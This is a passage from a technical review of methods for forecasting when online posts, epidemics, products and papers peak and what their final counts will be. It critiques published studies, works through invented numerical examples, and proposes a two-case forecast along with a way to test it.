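Both approaches found at least 99% of the articles that peaked within the time limit. The classifiers probably did so by predicting an early peak for almost every article, since the published figures imply about 19,500 to 19,800 such predictions at every time limit. Matching did better but still gave many false alarms. It starts 30 minutes after publication, so the first row tests whether it can recognise a peak that has already passed. Fewer than half of the peaks it reported there were real.

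The paper also reports 93% accuracy for matching at four hours. Another measure, the probability of ranking an early-peaking article ahead of a late-peaking one, stayed at about 0.75 to 0.77 for every time limit, so the 93% may mean only that more articles had peaked by four hours. Keneshloo and colleagues report that many forecasts were close to the actual peak time but give no average error in minutes.

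The method compares articles of different popularity by dividing each article's views by its highest number so far, because the true peak is unknown and the method does not forecast its height. Using the highest number so far in place of the true peak also makes the activate-decay algorithm's forecasts too low. Here it can distort the match as well, because an article whose views are still rising always appears to be at its peak.

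Sarkar and colleagues report much smaller errors for Weibo. Their best forecasts missed the period of fastest growth by 34 minutes on average and the start of the final decline by 81 minutes, for posts that typically spread over about a week. The forecasts used a measure of how well connected each resharing user was compared with that user's neighbours in the network. However, the model predicts only the time until the next reshare, and the researchers ended the data at the last reshare before the event. To use the forecast, someone would already have to know that the next reshare marks the peak or the start of the decline. The errors therefore don't show how far ahead the model could predict either event.

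Another method forecasts when an item will reach a chosen count, rather than when it will peak. In *Prediction of Virality Timing Using Cascades in Social Media*, Cheung, She and colleagues use the times of past shares and the links between users to estimate the reproduction number, R, and the typical time between one generation of shares and the next. If the latest generation contains D shares, the next ones should contain D R, D R² and so on. The method adds these up until the total reaches the target.

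In an invented example, a story has 1,000 votes, 60 of them in the latest generation, and R is 1.2. It will pass 2,000 votes in the eighth generation from now, a little over two hours away if each generation takes 17 minutes. The projected votes per generation never peak, because with a constant R above one each generation is larger than the last.

Cheung and colleagues tested the method on 293 Digg stories that reached 2,000 votes, and on 21 items that reached 2,000 shares in tweets with hashtags about Spain's 15-M protest movement. Once an item was halfway to the target, the predicted time to reach the target, measured from the start, was within 40% of the actual time. But the halfway count can come very late, since a story that grows exponentially from a single vote gets its 1,000th vote 91% of the way to its 2,000th. An error of 40% of the total time would then be more than four times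 as long as the remaining wait.

The test also left out items that never reached the target. The method did best when growth was still fast at the target, and it failed badly on a Digg story whose growth slowed at about 80% of the target. The method is most useful for a modest target that the item will reach before its peak.

### Alerts and past seasons in Santiago

Seasonal epidemics return every year, so past peaks provide some guidance. *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* (Henríquez, Báez and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the winter peak in children's admissions for respiratory infections at four hospitals in Santiago, Chile. The forecasts use each hospital's daily admissions, smoothed with a 15-day average and a second filter.

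The method then works in these steps:

1. An acceleration alert marks the day when growth is speeding up most.
2. A first estimate of the peak date adds the average time between this alert and the peak in past seasons.
3. A seasonal SIR model, in which transmission varies over the year and immunity wears off, gives a second estimate. The fitting procedure penalises peaks that differ greatly from past ones in height or timing.
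4. The forecast date is a weighted average of the two estimates, and the SIR model is meant to count for more as the season goes on.
5. Once growth has stopped speeding up, the SIR model also provides a forecast of the height.

The printed formula gives past seasons more weight over time, the opposite of what the text describes. It is unclear which version produced the results.

Henríquez and colleagues' detailed results for 2023 and 2024 do not support their conclusion that the method predicts the date of the peak with high accuracy two weeks ahead. The table below shows the average errors for the seven cases in which a hospital had a clear peak.

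| Time before the actual peak | Forecasts of the date | Average error in the date | Forecasts of the height | Average error in the height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3 of 7 | 7 days | none | – |
| Two weeks | 7 of 7 | 14 days | 5 of 7 | 40% too low |
| One week | 7 of 7 | 15 days | 6 of 7 | 18% too low |

The forecasts of the peak date did not improve in the last two weeks before the peak. One week before the peak, the stated ranges contained the actual date in only two of the seven cases. Two weeks before the 2023 peak at one hospital, the method estimated that the peak had occurred 13 days earlier.

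All seven peaks came between 8 and 26 June. Predicting the same date every year, whichever date from 4 to 30 June was chosen, would have given a smaller average error than the forecasts made two weeks ahead. The paper does not compare its method with such a rule, which hospitals could derive from past seasons. Its results for 2017 to 2024, excluding the two main pandemic years, are somewhat better. Those forecasts were made an average of 38 days before the peak and missed its date by an average of 11 days.

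The forecasts of peak height improved as the peak approached, and none in the table was too high. Two weeks before the largest peaks, which reached 20 admissions a day, the forecasts were 9 and 10. A hospital that planned its beds from those forecasts would have been badly short. A week later, the forecasts had risen to 16 and 17.

The 2024 season was unusual, with low peaks and irregular growth. Henríquez and colleagues think a new campaign to give children nirsevimab, an antibody against RSV, may partly explain this. Past seasons are less useful for forecasting after such a change.

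### Bending a forecast towards a peak

Many statistical methods extend recent growth into the future and have no reason to predict a peak. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, add one with a correction they call epimodulation. It takes any existing forecast and multiplies each future value by

e^(−θ × sum of the forecast values up to that point).

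The idea comes from the SIR model, where each infection leaves fewer people to infect. The constant θ (theta) sets the strength of the correction. In an invented example, a method predicts that weekly admissions will grow by 20% a week, and θ is 0.0001.

| Weeks ahead | Original forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 905 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 963 |
| 3 | 1,440 | 1,001 |
| 4 | 1,728 | 1,010 |
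| 5 | 2,074 | 985 |

The corrected forecast peaks in week four, but the timing and height of this peak depend on θ. The researchers choose θ by repeating past forecasts and finding the value that would have made them most accurate.

They applied the correction to three standard statistical methods and forecast hospital admissions in American states and territories up to four weeks ahead. For COVID-19, it reduced the average error by about 10% overall and by 21% in January and February 2022, during the first Omicron wave. For influenza, it reduced the error by about 20% overall and by 25% during the 2022–23 wave. Most of the benefit came in longer-range forecasts. For COVID-19, the error fell by 11 to 15% four weeks ahead, but one week ahead the change ranged from a 6% decrease to a 2% increase. The correction also improved the main American ensemble of COVID-19 forecasts, by 5% overall and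 by 10% in the weeks before peaks.

These figures do not measure the error in the date or height of the peak. The Omicron period also includes several weeks of decline, when a correction that lowers forecasts is likely to help. Epimodulation cannot raise a forecast that is too low, because its multiplier is never above one. Forecasts were usually too low while American COVID-19 cases were rising.

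The correction also can't help with the first wave of a new disease. In a simulated epidemic, the estimate of θ stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow, so the corrected and original forecasts were identical until then. For later waves, θ reflects how earlier waves turned around, so a much larger wave could continue well past the predicted peak. Gibson and colleagues recommend testing the correction on past data before using it in a real outbreak.

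### Neural networks and epidemic equations

Neural networks can learn complicated patterns but have no built-in account of how epidemics spread, while SIR-type models have one but can't learn such patterns. Su, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, tried several ways of combining them, most of which failed. Networks that had to keep the three SIR groups adding up to the whole population matched the first 20% of a simulated epidemic almost exactly but forecast the rest badly. Penalising the network for violating the SIR equations worked when immunity was permanent. When immunity wore off and the network was given only the number of infected people, long-range forecasts failed again, because too many combinations of susceptible and immune people fitted the same data.

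The EpiNode model first splits the series of infections into a slow trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and leftover noise. It extends the trend as a straight line and repeats the last seasonal cycle. Neural networks use these components to estimate how the rates of transmission, recovery and loss of immunity change over time, and a version of the SIR model with temporary immunity turns those rates into a forecast.

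They tested it on weekly data on influenza-like illness from one region of the United States from July 2022 to July 2025, and scored it on the largest peak in the forecast period.

| Model | Average error in the peak's timing | Error in the peak's height |
|---|---|---|
| EpiNode | 0 weeks | 0.018 too low |
| TimeMixer++ (neural network only) | 1 week late | 0.004 too low |
| Five other models | 28 weeks late | – |

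The peak heights are on the scale of the infection data. EpiNode estimated the timing of the peak most accurately. TimeMixer++ came closer than EpiNode to the peak's height but was less accurate over the whole forecast period.

The timing result is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from a single peak. The researchers trained EpiNode several times from different random starting points, and the forecasts varied by about 0.7 weeks, but that variation measures how consistent the training is rather than how far off the model would be in another season. EpiNode also builds the previous seasonal cycle into its forecast, and influenza in the United States usually peaks in winter. The models that were 28 weeks late put the peak in the wrong half of the year, so beating them does not show that EpiNode would beat a forecast that repeats the previous year's peak week.

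## How can the final count be forecast while the peak is still unknown?

An item's own early data reveal little about its final count, so forecasters add information from items whose histories are complete. Earlier posts, products or epidemics show how much a similar early count usually grows and how widely the outcomes vary. The lower bound that Baek and colleagues proved applies only to unbiased estimates from the item's own data, so it does not rule out this approach.

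### One multiplier for every item

Gabor Szabo and Bernardo Huberman used a simple version of this idea in *Predicting the popularity of online content*. They compared early counts on Digg and YouTube with the counts after 30 days, and described the relationship as

ln(final count) = ln(early count) + b + error.

The model predicts the logarithm of the final count by adding a constant, b, to the logarithm of the early count, whose coefficient is fixed at one. The forecast is therefore the early count multiplied by e^b, so an item with twice as many early votes gets twice the forecast. For YouTube videos, the multiplier from day 7 to day 30 was 2.13.

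The best multiplier depends on how the forecaster scores errors. Using e^b forecasts the median outcome. To forecast the average outcome, Szabo and Huberman multiply e^b by e^(v/2), where v is the variance of the errors. To minimise the squared percentage error, they instead use the multiplier Σa/Σa², summed over all past items, where a is the share of its final count that each item had reached at the same age.

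In an invented example, half of all posts have peaked by a certain age and will still grow by a factor of 1.5, while the rest have not peaked and will grow by a factor of 3.5. A new post with 4,000 shares at that age will therefore end at 6,000 or 14,000.

| Aim of the forecast | Multiplier | Forecast | Error if the post has peaked | Error if it has not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome | 2.29 | 9,165 | 53% too high | 35% too low |
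| Average outcome | 2.51 | 10,026 | 67% too high | 28% too low |
| Lowest squared percentage error | 1.81 | 7,241 | 21% too high | 48% too low |

Like a single correction to the running maximum, each multiplier is a compromise between items that have peaked and items that have not. More past data would not help, because the regression has no variable for whether an item has peaked. Szabo and Huberman do not report errors separately for these two groups. They write that forecasts reached 10% accuracy after about two hours on Digg and ten days on YouTube. This probably refers to their squared percentage error, in which case the typical error was about 32%.

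Past items are also useful only if their early counts are comparable with the new item's. A Digg story that reached the front page at noon got about 400 votes in the next two hours, while one that reached it at midnight got about 200. Szabo and Huberman corrected for this by measuring a story's age in total votes cast on front-page stories rather than in hours.

### Priors from earlier products

A single multiplier gives data from earlier items the same weight throughout a new item's life. In Lenk and Rao's *New Models from Old* (1990), that weight shrinks as the new product's sales arrive. The method fits a Bass curve to those sales, starting from a prior for the ceiling and the coefficients of innovation and imitation. The prior comes from the sales histories of a variety of earlier products.

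The method is called hierarchical Bayes because it has two levels of priors. The first describes how the parameters vary from product to product. The second describes the uncertainty about the parameters' average and spread, which a limited number of past products can't show exactly. Before launch, the forecast is based on the earlier products alone. Lenk and Rao contrast this method with others that give reasonable forecasts only after sales have peaked.

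In a simplified example, only the ceiling is updated. Suppose the ceilings of earlier products centre on 1 million buyers, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5. The new product's own sales suggest a ceiling of 300,000. The logarithm of the combined estimate is the average of the two logarithms, each weighted by the inverse of its variance.

| Stage | Standard deviation of the estimate from sales alone (logarithm) | Weight on earlier products | Combined estimate | 95% interval |
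|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | – | 100% | 1,000,000 | 375,000 to 2,660,000 |
| Early sales | 1.0 | 80% | 786,000 | 327,000 to 1,890,000 |
| Later sales | 0.25 | 20% | 382,000 | 246,000 to 592,000 |

The second level of priors widens these intervals. An average estimated from only three earlier products is uncertain, which raises the standard deviation before launch from 0.5 to about 0.58. Uncertainty about how much products vary raises it further.

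Priors on the other parameters also help, because the ceiling and the coefficient of imitation trade off against each other. A low ceiling requires a high coefficient, and if coefficients that high were rare among earlier products, the prior makes that combination less plausible.

### Regions that had already peaked

COVID-19 reached different parts of the United States at different times, so places hit earlier could serve as past items for those hit later. Baek and colleagues used this to produce one of the first widely available forecasts for American counties. They had to estimate N, the population size in their SIR model, which depends on the share of infections that the authorities detect.

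The method first fits the SIR model to regions where daily cases have fallen below a set fraction of their running maximum. This gives an estimate of N as a share of each region's population. The share depends on characteristics such as family size, age, poverty and how urban the region is, plus a leftover term for whatever these do not explain. For regions that have not peaked, the method then calculates N from the same characteristics and sets the leftover term to zero.

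The second stage keeps these values of N and estimates how fast the disease spreads in each region from that region's cases and mobile phone data on how many people stayed at home. The stages are separate because, by the theorem, a region's early cases give a much better estimate of the speed of spread than of N.

Suppose two regions are past their peaks, and N was 2% of the population in one and 3% in the other. For a region of 800,000 people with characteristics halfway between theirs, the forecast N might be about 2.5%, or 20,000, even if the region has had only a few hundred cases.

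Baek and colleagues tested the method on daily data from March to May 2020, for regions larger than counties, typically seven to a state. They forecast total cases by 21 May and the highest daily count, and compared three ways of finding N:

- Plain maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed cases most probable, did badly until shortly before 21 May.
- The two-stage method had much lower errors for forecasts made well before that date, and similar errors close to it.
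- An idealised version, which took N from later data, had low errors from the start.

The test covered only regions that had peaked by 21 May, so it left out places where cases kept rising. In those places, an N borrowed from regions with early peaks was most likely to be too small. The totals on 21 May were also not final counts. In a separate comparison across states, the two-stage method had lower percentage errors than a widely used model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. This is weak evidence, because the two-stage method's errors were for infections and the other model's were for deaths.

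### Journals as a substitute for early citations

A new paper has almost no citations, so a forecast can also use its journal's impact factor, which is the average number of citations in a year to articles the journal published in the previous two years. Abramo, D'Angelo and Felici (2019), in *Predicting publication long-term impact through a combination of early citations*, measured how much the impact factor adds to a forecast based on early citations. They used both to forecast the citations that 123,128 papers by Italian scientists from 2004 to 2006 would have nine years after publication. They divided each figure by the average for its field.

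The table shows their results for 1,113 papers in chemical engineering. The last column shows their formula applied to an invented paper with half the average number of citations, published in a journal with twice the average impact factor.

| Years since publication | Weight on the journal | Weight on citations so far | Variation explained | Forecast, relative to the average paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
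| 0 | 0.475 | 0.661 | 16% | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0.174 | 0.968 | 45% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 1.088 | 67% | 0.66 |
| 3 | −0.040 | 1.127 | 81% | 0.53 |

In the year of publication, this paper looks better than average because of its journal. Three years later, its own record has replaced the journal's as the basis for the forecast, much as sales replace the prior for a new product. Explained variation rises partly because the nine-year total includes the early citations.

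A journal's impact factor is a weak predictor of final citation counts for papers that nobody has cited yet. Among the 94,428 papers across all fields with no citations in their year of publication, it explained about 5% of the variation in nine-year citation totals. Among the 43,770 still uncited a year later, it explained 0.3%. After three years, the median forecast error was 24% for the most cited tenth of cited papers and 52% for the least cited tenth.

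Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman (2018), in *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications*, used the same two predictors to forecast a range. Their formula for a given percentile of future citations is

C × (impact factor)^β × (early citations + 0.5)^γ,

where C, β and γ differ from one percentile to the next. Early citations are those from the year of publication and the year after, and the 0.5 keeps the forecast above zero for uncited papers. They fitted the formula to 56,207 physics papers from 1984 and their citations up to 2013. Both predictors improved the fit. They had less influence on the higher percentiles, so neither says much about how far an exceptional paper will go.

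### When the new item is unlike the old ones

Using past items biases the forecast towards them. If the true ceiling in the product example is 300,000, the combined estimate is 2.6 times too high in the early stage and still 27% too high later. The first two 95% intervals don't contain the true value. At that point, the forecaster cannot tell whether the product is unusual or its early sales are misleading.

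Lenk and Rao note that their method can include outside variables, so the prior could depend on the product's price, for example. This helps only if earlier products differed in those variables.

An epidemic forecast from 2020 shows how large the bias can be. Duan, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Predication of Inflection Point and Outbreak Size of COVID-19 in New Epicentres*, fitted S-shaped curves to 12 countries and regions together, treating the parameters of each as draws from a common distribution. Nine of the 12 had, in their view, been through almost a full curve by mid-June. The other three borrowed from them:

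| Region | Forecast final count | Range | Forecast date of the turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | about 2.5 million | 1.1 to 4.3 million | 23 June 2020 |
| India | about 2.5 million | 1.1 to 4.3 million | 26 July 2020 |
| Africa | 3.9 million | 2.2 to 6.0 million | 13 September 2020 |

India alone passed 10 million reported cases in December 2020. The curves that Duan and colleagues borrowed covered only first waves, which lockdowns had helped to end. Australia, with a fitted ceiling of about 7,200 cases, later had far larger waves. The method allowed for differences between countries, but not for the possibility that all of the borrowed curves were incomplete.

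A related bias arises when the items a forecaster learns from started at about the same time as the items being forecast, because the ones that have already finished are the fast ones. Suppose 60 of the posts published one morning finish by noon with an average of 500 shares, while the other 40 will take days and average 2,000. A forecaster who learns only from the finished posts will expect about 500 shares for the slow ones. Forecasters can avoid this by learning from posts published weeks earlier, all of which have finished. Forecasts from the two-stage county method were needed too soon for that, so the regions past their peak that it used may have been biased toward fast ones.

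A formula fitted to old items can also go out of date. Stegehuis and colleagues fitted theirs to physics papers from 1990 and applied it to papers from 2000. The forecasts were too low, since only about 43% of the newer papers had fewer citations than their forecast median, when half should have. They attribute this to reference lists growing longer, which gave papers in general more citations. When they divided all counts by the average for papers of the same year, the forecasts became about as accurate as for the 1990 papers.

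That correction works for comparing papers. But to convert the result back into a citation count, a forecaster in 2001 would also have needed the average ten-year count for papers from 2000, which nobody knew until 2010.

### What learned models add

Neural networks can learn which early patterns lead to which final counts by training on thousands of finished items together. Two studies from 2026 report the networks' forecast errors for several observation windows.

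*Physics-Informed Neural Network with Adaptive Clustering Learning Mechanism for Information Popularity Prediction* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural network with the Richards curve. One part of the network forecasts an item's further growth directly, while another estimates the parameters of the item's Richards curve. Training penalises the network when the two forecasts disagree or when the curve does not match the early counts. The network also sorts items into up to five groups and uses the typical features of an item's group in its forecast. It assigns these groups from early data, so a forecaster could do the same, which was not possible with the groups of London and Barcelona venues described earlier.

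*Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* tests several networks on discussion threads from Bluesky, a service like Twitter, and from three Reddit communities. Its own model, MMG-PopNet, combines the text of the posts, any image in the opening post, the timing of replies and who replied to whom.

Both studies measure squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The table converts these errors into factors. A factor of 2 means a typical forecast is double or half the actual number.

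| What is forecast | Observation windows | Typical error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| People taking part in a Bluesky thread | 0, 2, 10 and 20 minutes | 1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 |
| The same, Reddit's r/Gaming | 0, 20, 50 and 90 minutes | 3.7, 3.0, 2.4, 2.2 |
| The same, Reddit's r/Futurology | 0, 30, 90 and 180 minutes | 3.9, 3.2, 2.4, 1.9 |
| Further forwards of a Weibo post | 1, 2 and 3 hours | 3.9, 3.7, 3.7 |
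| Further uses of a Twitter hashtag | 2, 4 and 6 days | 3.2, 2.9, 2.8 |
| Further citations of a physics paper | 3, 6 and 9 years | 4.0, 3.4, 3.0 |

The last three rows cover only growth after the window, which is harder to forecast than a total that includes the events so far. Jin and colleagues also report percentage errors of 24 to 41%. The typical misses are so large that these percentages probably refer to the logarithms of the counts, so they aren't comparable with the 27% and 35% for WeChat.

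On r/Futurology, the error halved early in the discussions. After three hours, threads had received only 16% of their final number of posts. Timing mattered most for forecasting the number of participants, and removing it raised the squared error by 21% on the two communities tested. For the Weibo posts, with one hour of data, leaving out the Richards curve raised the squared error by 14%, and leaving out the groups raised it by 5%.

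The benchmark also offers some evidence on unlike items. Training one model on all the threads greatly reduced errors on Reddit, but on Bluesky a model trained only on Bluesky threads did slightly better.

The researchers also tested large language models on the Bluesky threads, and all did worse than MMG-PopNet on every measure and window. The models did worst when given only the new thread. When there were few or no replies, showing them four past threads with similar opening posts worked about as well as, or better than, fine-tuning them on past threads. Fine-tuning worked better in longer windows. These results may not hold for other language models or prompts.

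Neither study's main results separate items whose peak was known from items whose peak was not, so we don't know how an unseen peak affects these models' errors. Both tests also rely on information that a forecaster would lack. The benchmark leaves out threads that received no more replies after the window, which nobody could have known at the time. The Weibo posts in Jin and colleagues' study all date from the daytime of 1 June 2016, and the network learned from their 24-hour counts, which did not yet exist at the time of the forecasts. A real forecaster would have had to learn from earlier days, when the news was different.

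### A forecast with two cases

The weakness of the single multiplier suggests a direct remedy, which is to make one forecast for the case where the peak has passed and another for the case where it has not, and weight them by the probability of each. If w is the probability that the peak has passed, then

mean forecast = w × (mean if passed) + (1 − w) × (mean if not passed).

The forecaster can estimate all the parts from past posts, because their peak times are on record. The forecaster finds past posts that looked like the new one at the same age, for example in how far the rate had fallen below its running maximum and how long ago that maximum was. The share of them that never exceeded that maximum again is an estimate of w, a probability that replaces a yes-or-no rule for detecting the peak. The later growth of the posts that had already peaked gives the forecast if the new post has peaked,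 and the later growth of the others gives the forecast if it has not.

Suppose the post with 4,000 shares is similar to 1,000 past posts, 600 of which had peaked, so w is 60%. Those 600 got a median of 2,000 further shares, and the other 400 got a median of 10,000. Within each group, the logarithm of the further shares follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for the posts that had peaked and 0.8 for the others.

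To find the 80% interval, the forecaster needs the totals that the post has a 10% and a 90% chance of staying below. For any total x, that chance is

w × (chance if passed) + (1 − w) × (chance if not passed).

Averaging the ends of the two separate intervals would give a wrong answer. The table shows the correct results for several values of w.

| Probability that the peak has passed | Median | Mean | 80% interval |
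|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,000 | 6,200 | 5,200 to 7,300 |
| 90% | 6,100 | 7,300 | 5,200 to 8,600 |
| 60% | 6,800 | 10,800 | 5,300 to 21,200 |
| 30% | 10,400 | 14,300 | 5,600 to 27,500 |
| 0% | 14,000 | 17,800 | 7,600 to 31,900 |

At 60%, the mean forecast is 10,800 shares, but the post has only about an 11% chance of ending between 9,000 and 13,000. It will probably end well below or well above the mean. The mean is still the right figure for planning capacity across thousands of posts, because the errors cancel out. For a decision about one post, the two cases are more informative than any single number.

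The upper end of the interval rises from 8,600 to 21,200 as w falls from 90% to 60%, while the median hardly changes. Being overconfident that the peak has passed therefore makes the interval far too narrow.

None of the studies discussed here has tested this combination. Like any method that relies on data from old posts, it will get both the probability and the two forecasts wrong if new posts behave differently.

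### How to test it

A fair test reproduces the conditions of a real forecast. The researcher takes finished posts and forecasts the final count of each at several fixed ages, such as one, two, four and eight hours. For each forecast, the method may learn only from posts whose final counts were already known at that time. The same posts should be used at every age, including those that finished early, because otherwise the error may differ between ages only because the posts differ.

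The probabilities need a separate test. When forecasts give a 60% chance that the peak has passed, it should have passed in about 60% of cases.

Next come the signed errors and the coverage of the intervals, for all posts together and then split by peak status. As with the WeChat articles, this split uses hindsight, so even a perfect two-case forecast is biased within each group. In the example with w at 60%, the mean forecast of 10,800 is on average about 4,600 shares too high for posts that had peaked and 7,000 too low for the others. Weighted by 60% and 40%, these errors cancel exactly. Coverage differs between the groups in the same way:

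| Probability that the peak has passed | Coverage of the 80% interval, all posts | Posts that had peaked | Posts that had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 84% | 74% |
| 90% | 80% | 87% | 16% |

The 16% coverage is low because it includes only the one post in ten for which the less likely outcome occurred, even though the 90% probability was correct. Widening the intervals until they covered 80% of these posts would make them far too wide for the other nine. Calibration should therefore be judged by the bias and coverage among forecasts with a similar w, which the forecaster knew in advance. Splitting the posts by whether they had actually peaked is useful for comparing methods, since a better method should tell the two groups apart earlier and so reduce the errors in both.

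Comparing the forecast with three simpler ones would show where any improvement comes from. The first uses the single multiplier, the second scales the standard curve to the running maximum, and the third is a two-case forecast that gives every post of the same age the same w. The third comparison would isolate the value of judging each post separately. To compare intervals fairly, the researcher can add the width of each 80% interval to ten times the distance by which it missed, if it did. This standard score penalises both needlessly wide intervals and overconfident ones.

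With 400 independent posts in a group, chance alone can move a measured coverage of 80% by about four percentage points in either direction. The margin is wider for real posts because they are not independent. A big news event can lift many of them on the same day, and forecasts of one post at different ages share the same outcome. The margin of error should therefore be calculated by resampling whole days of posts rather than individual forecasts.
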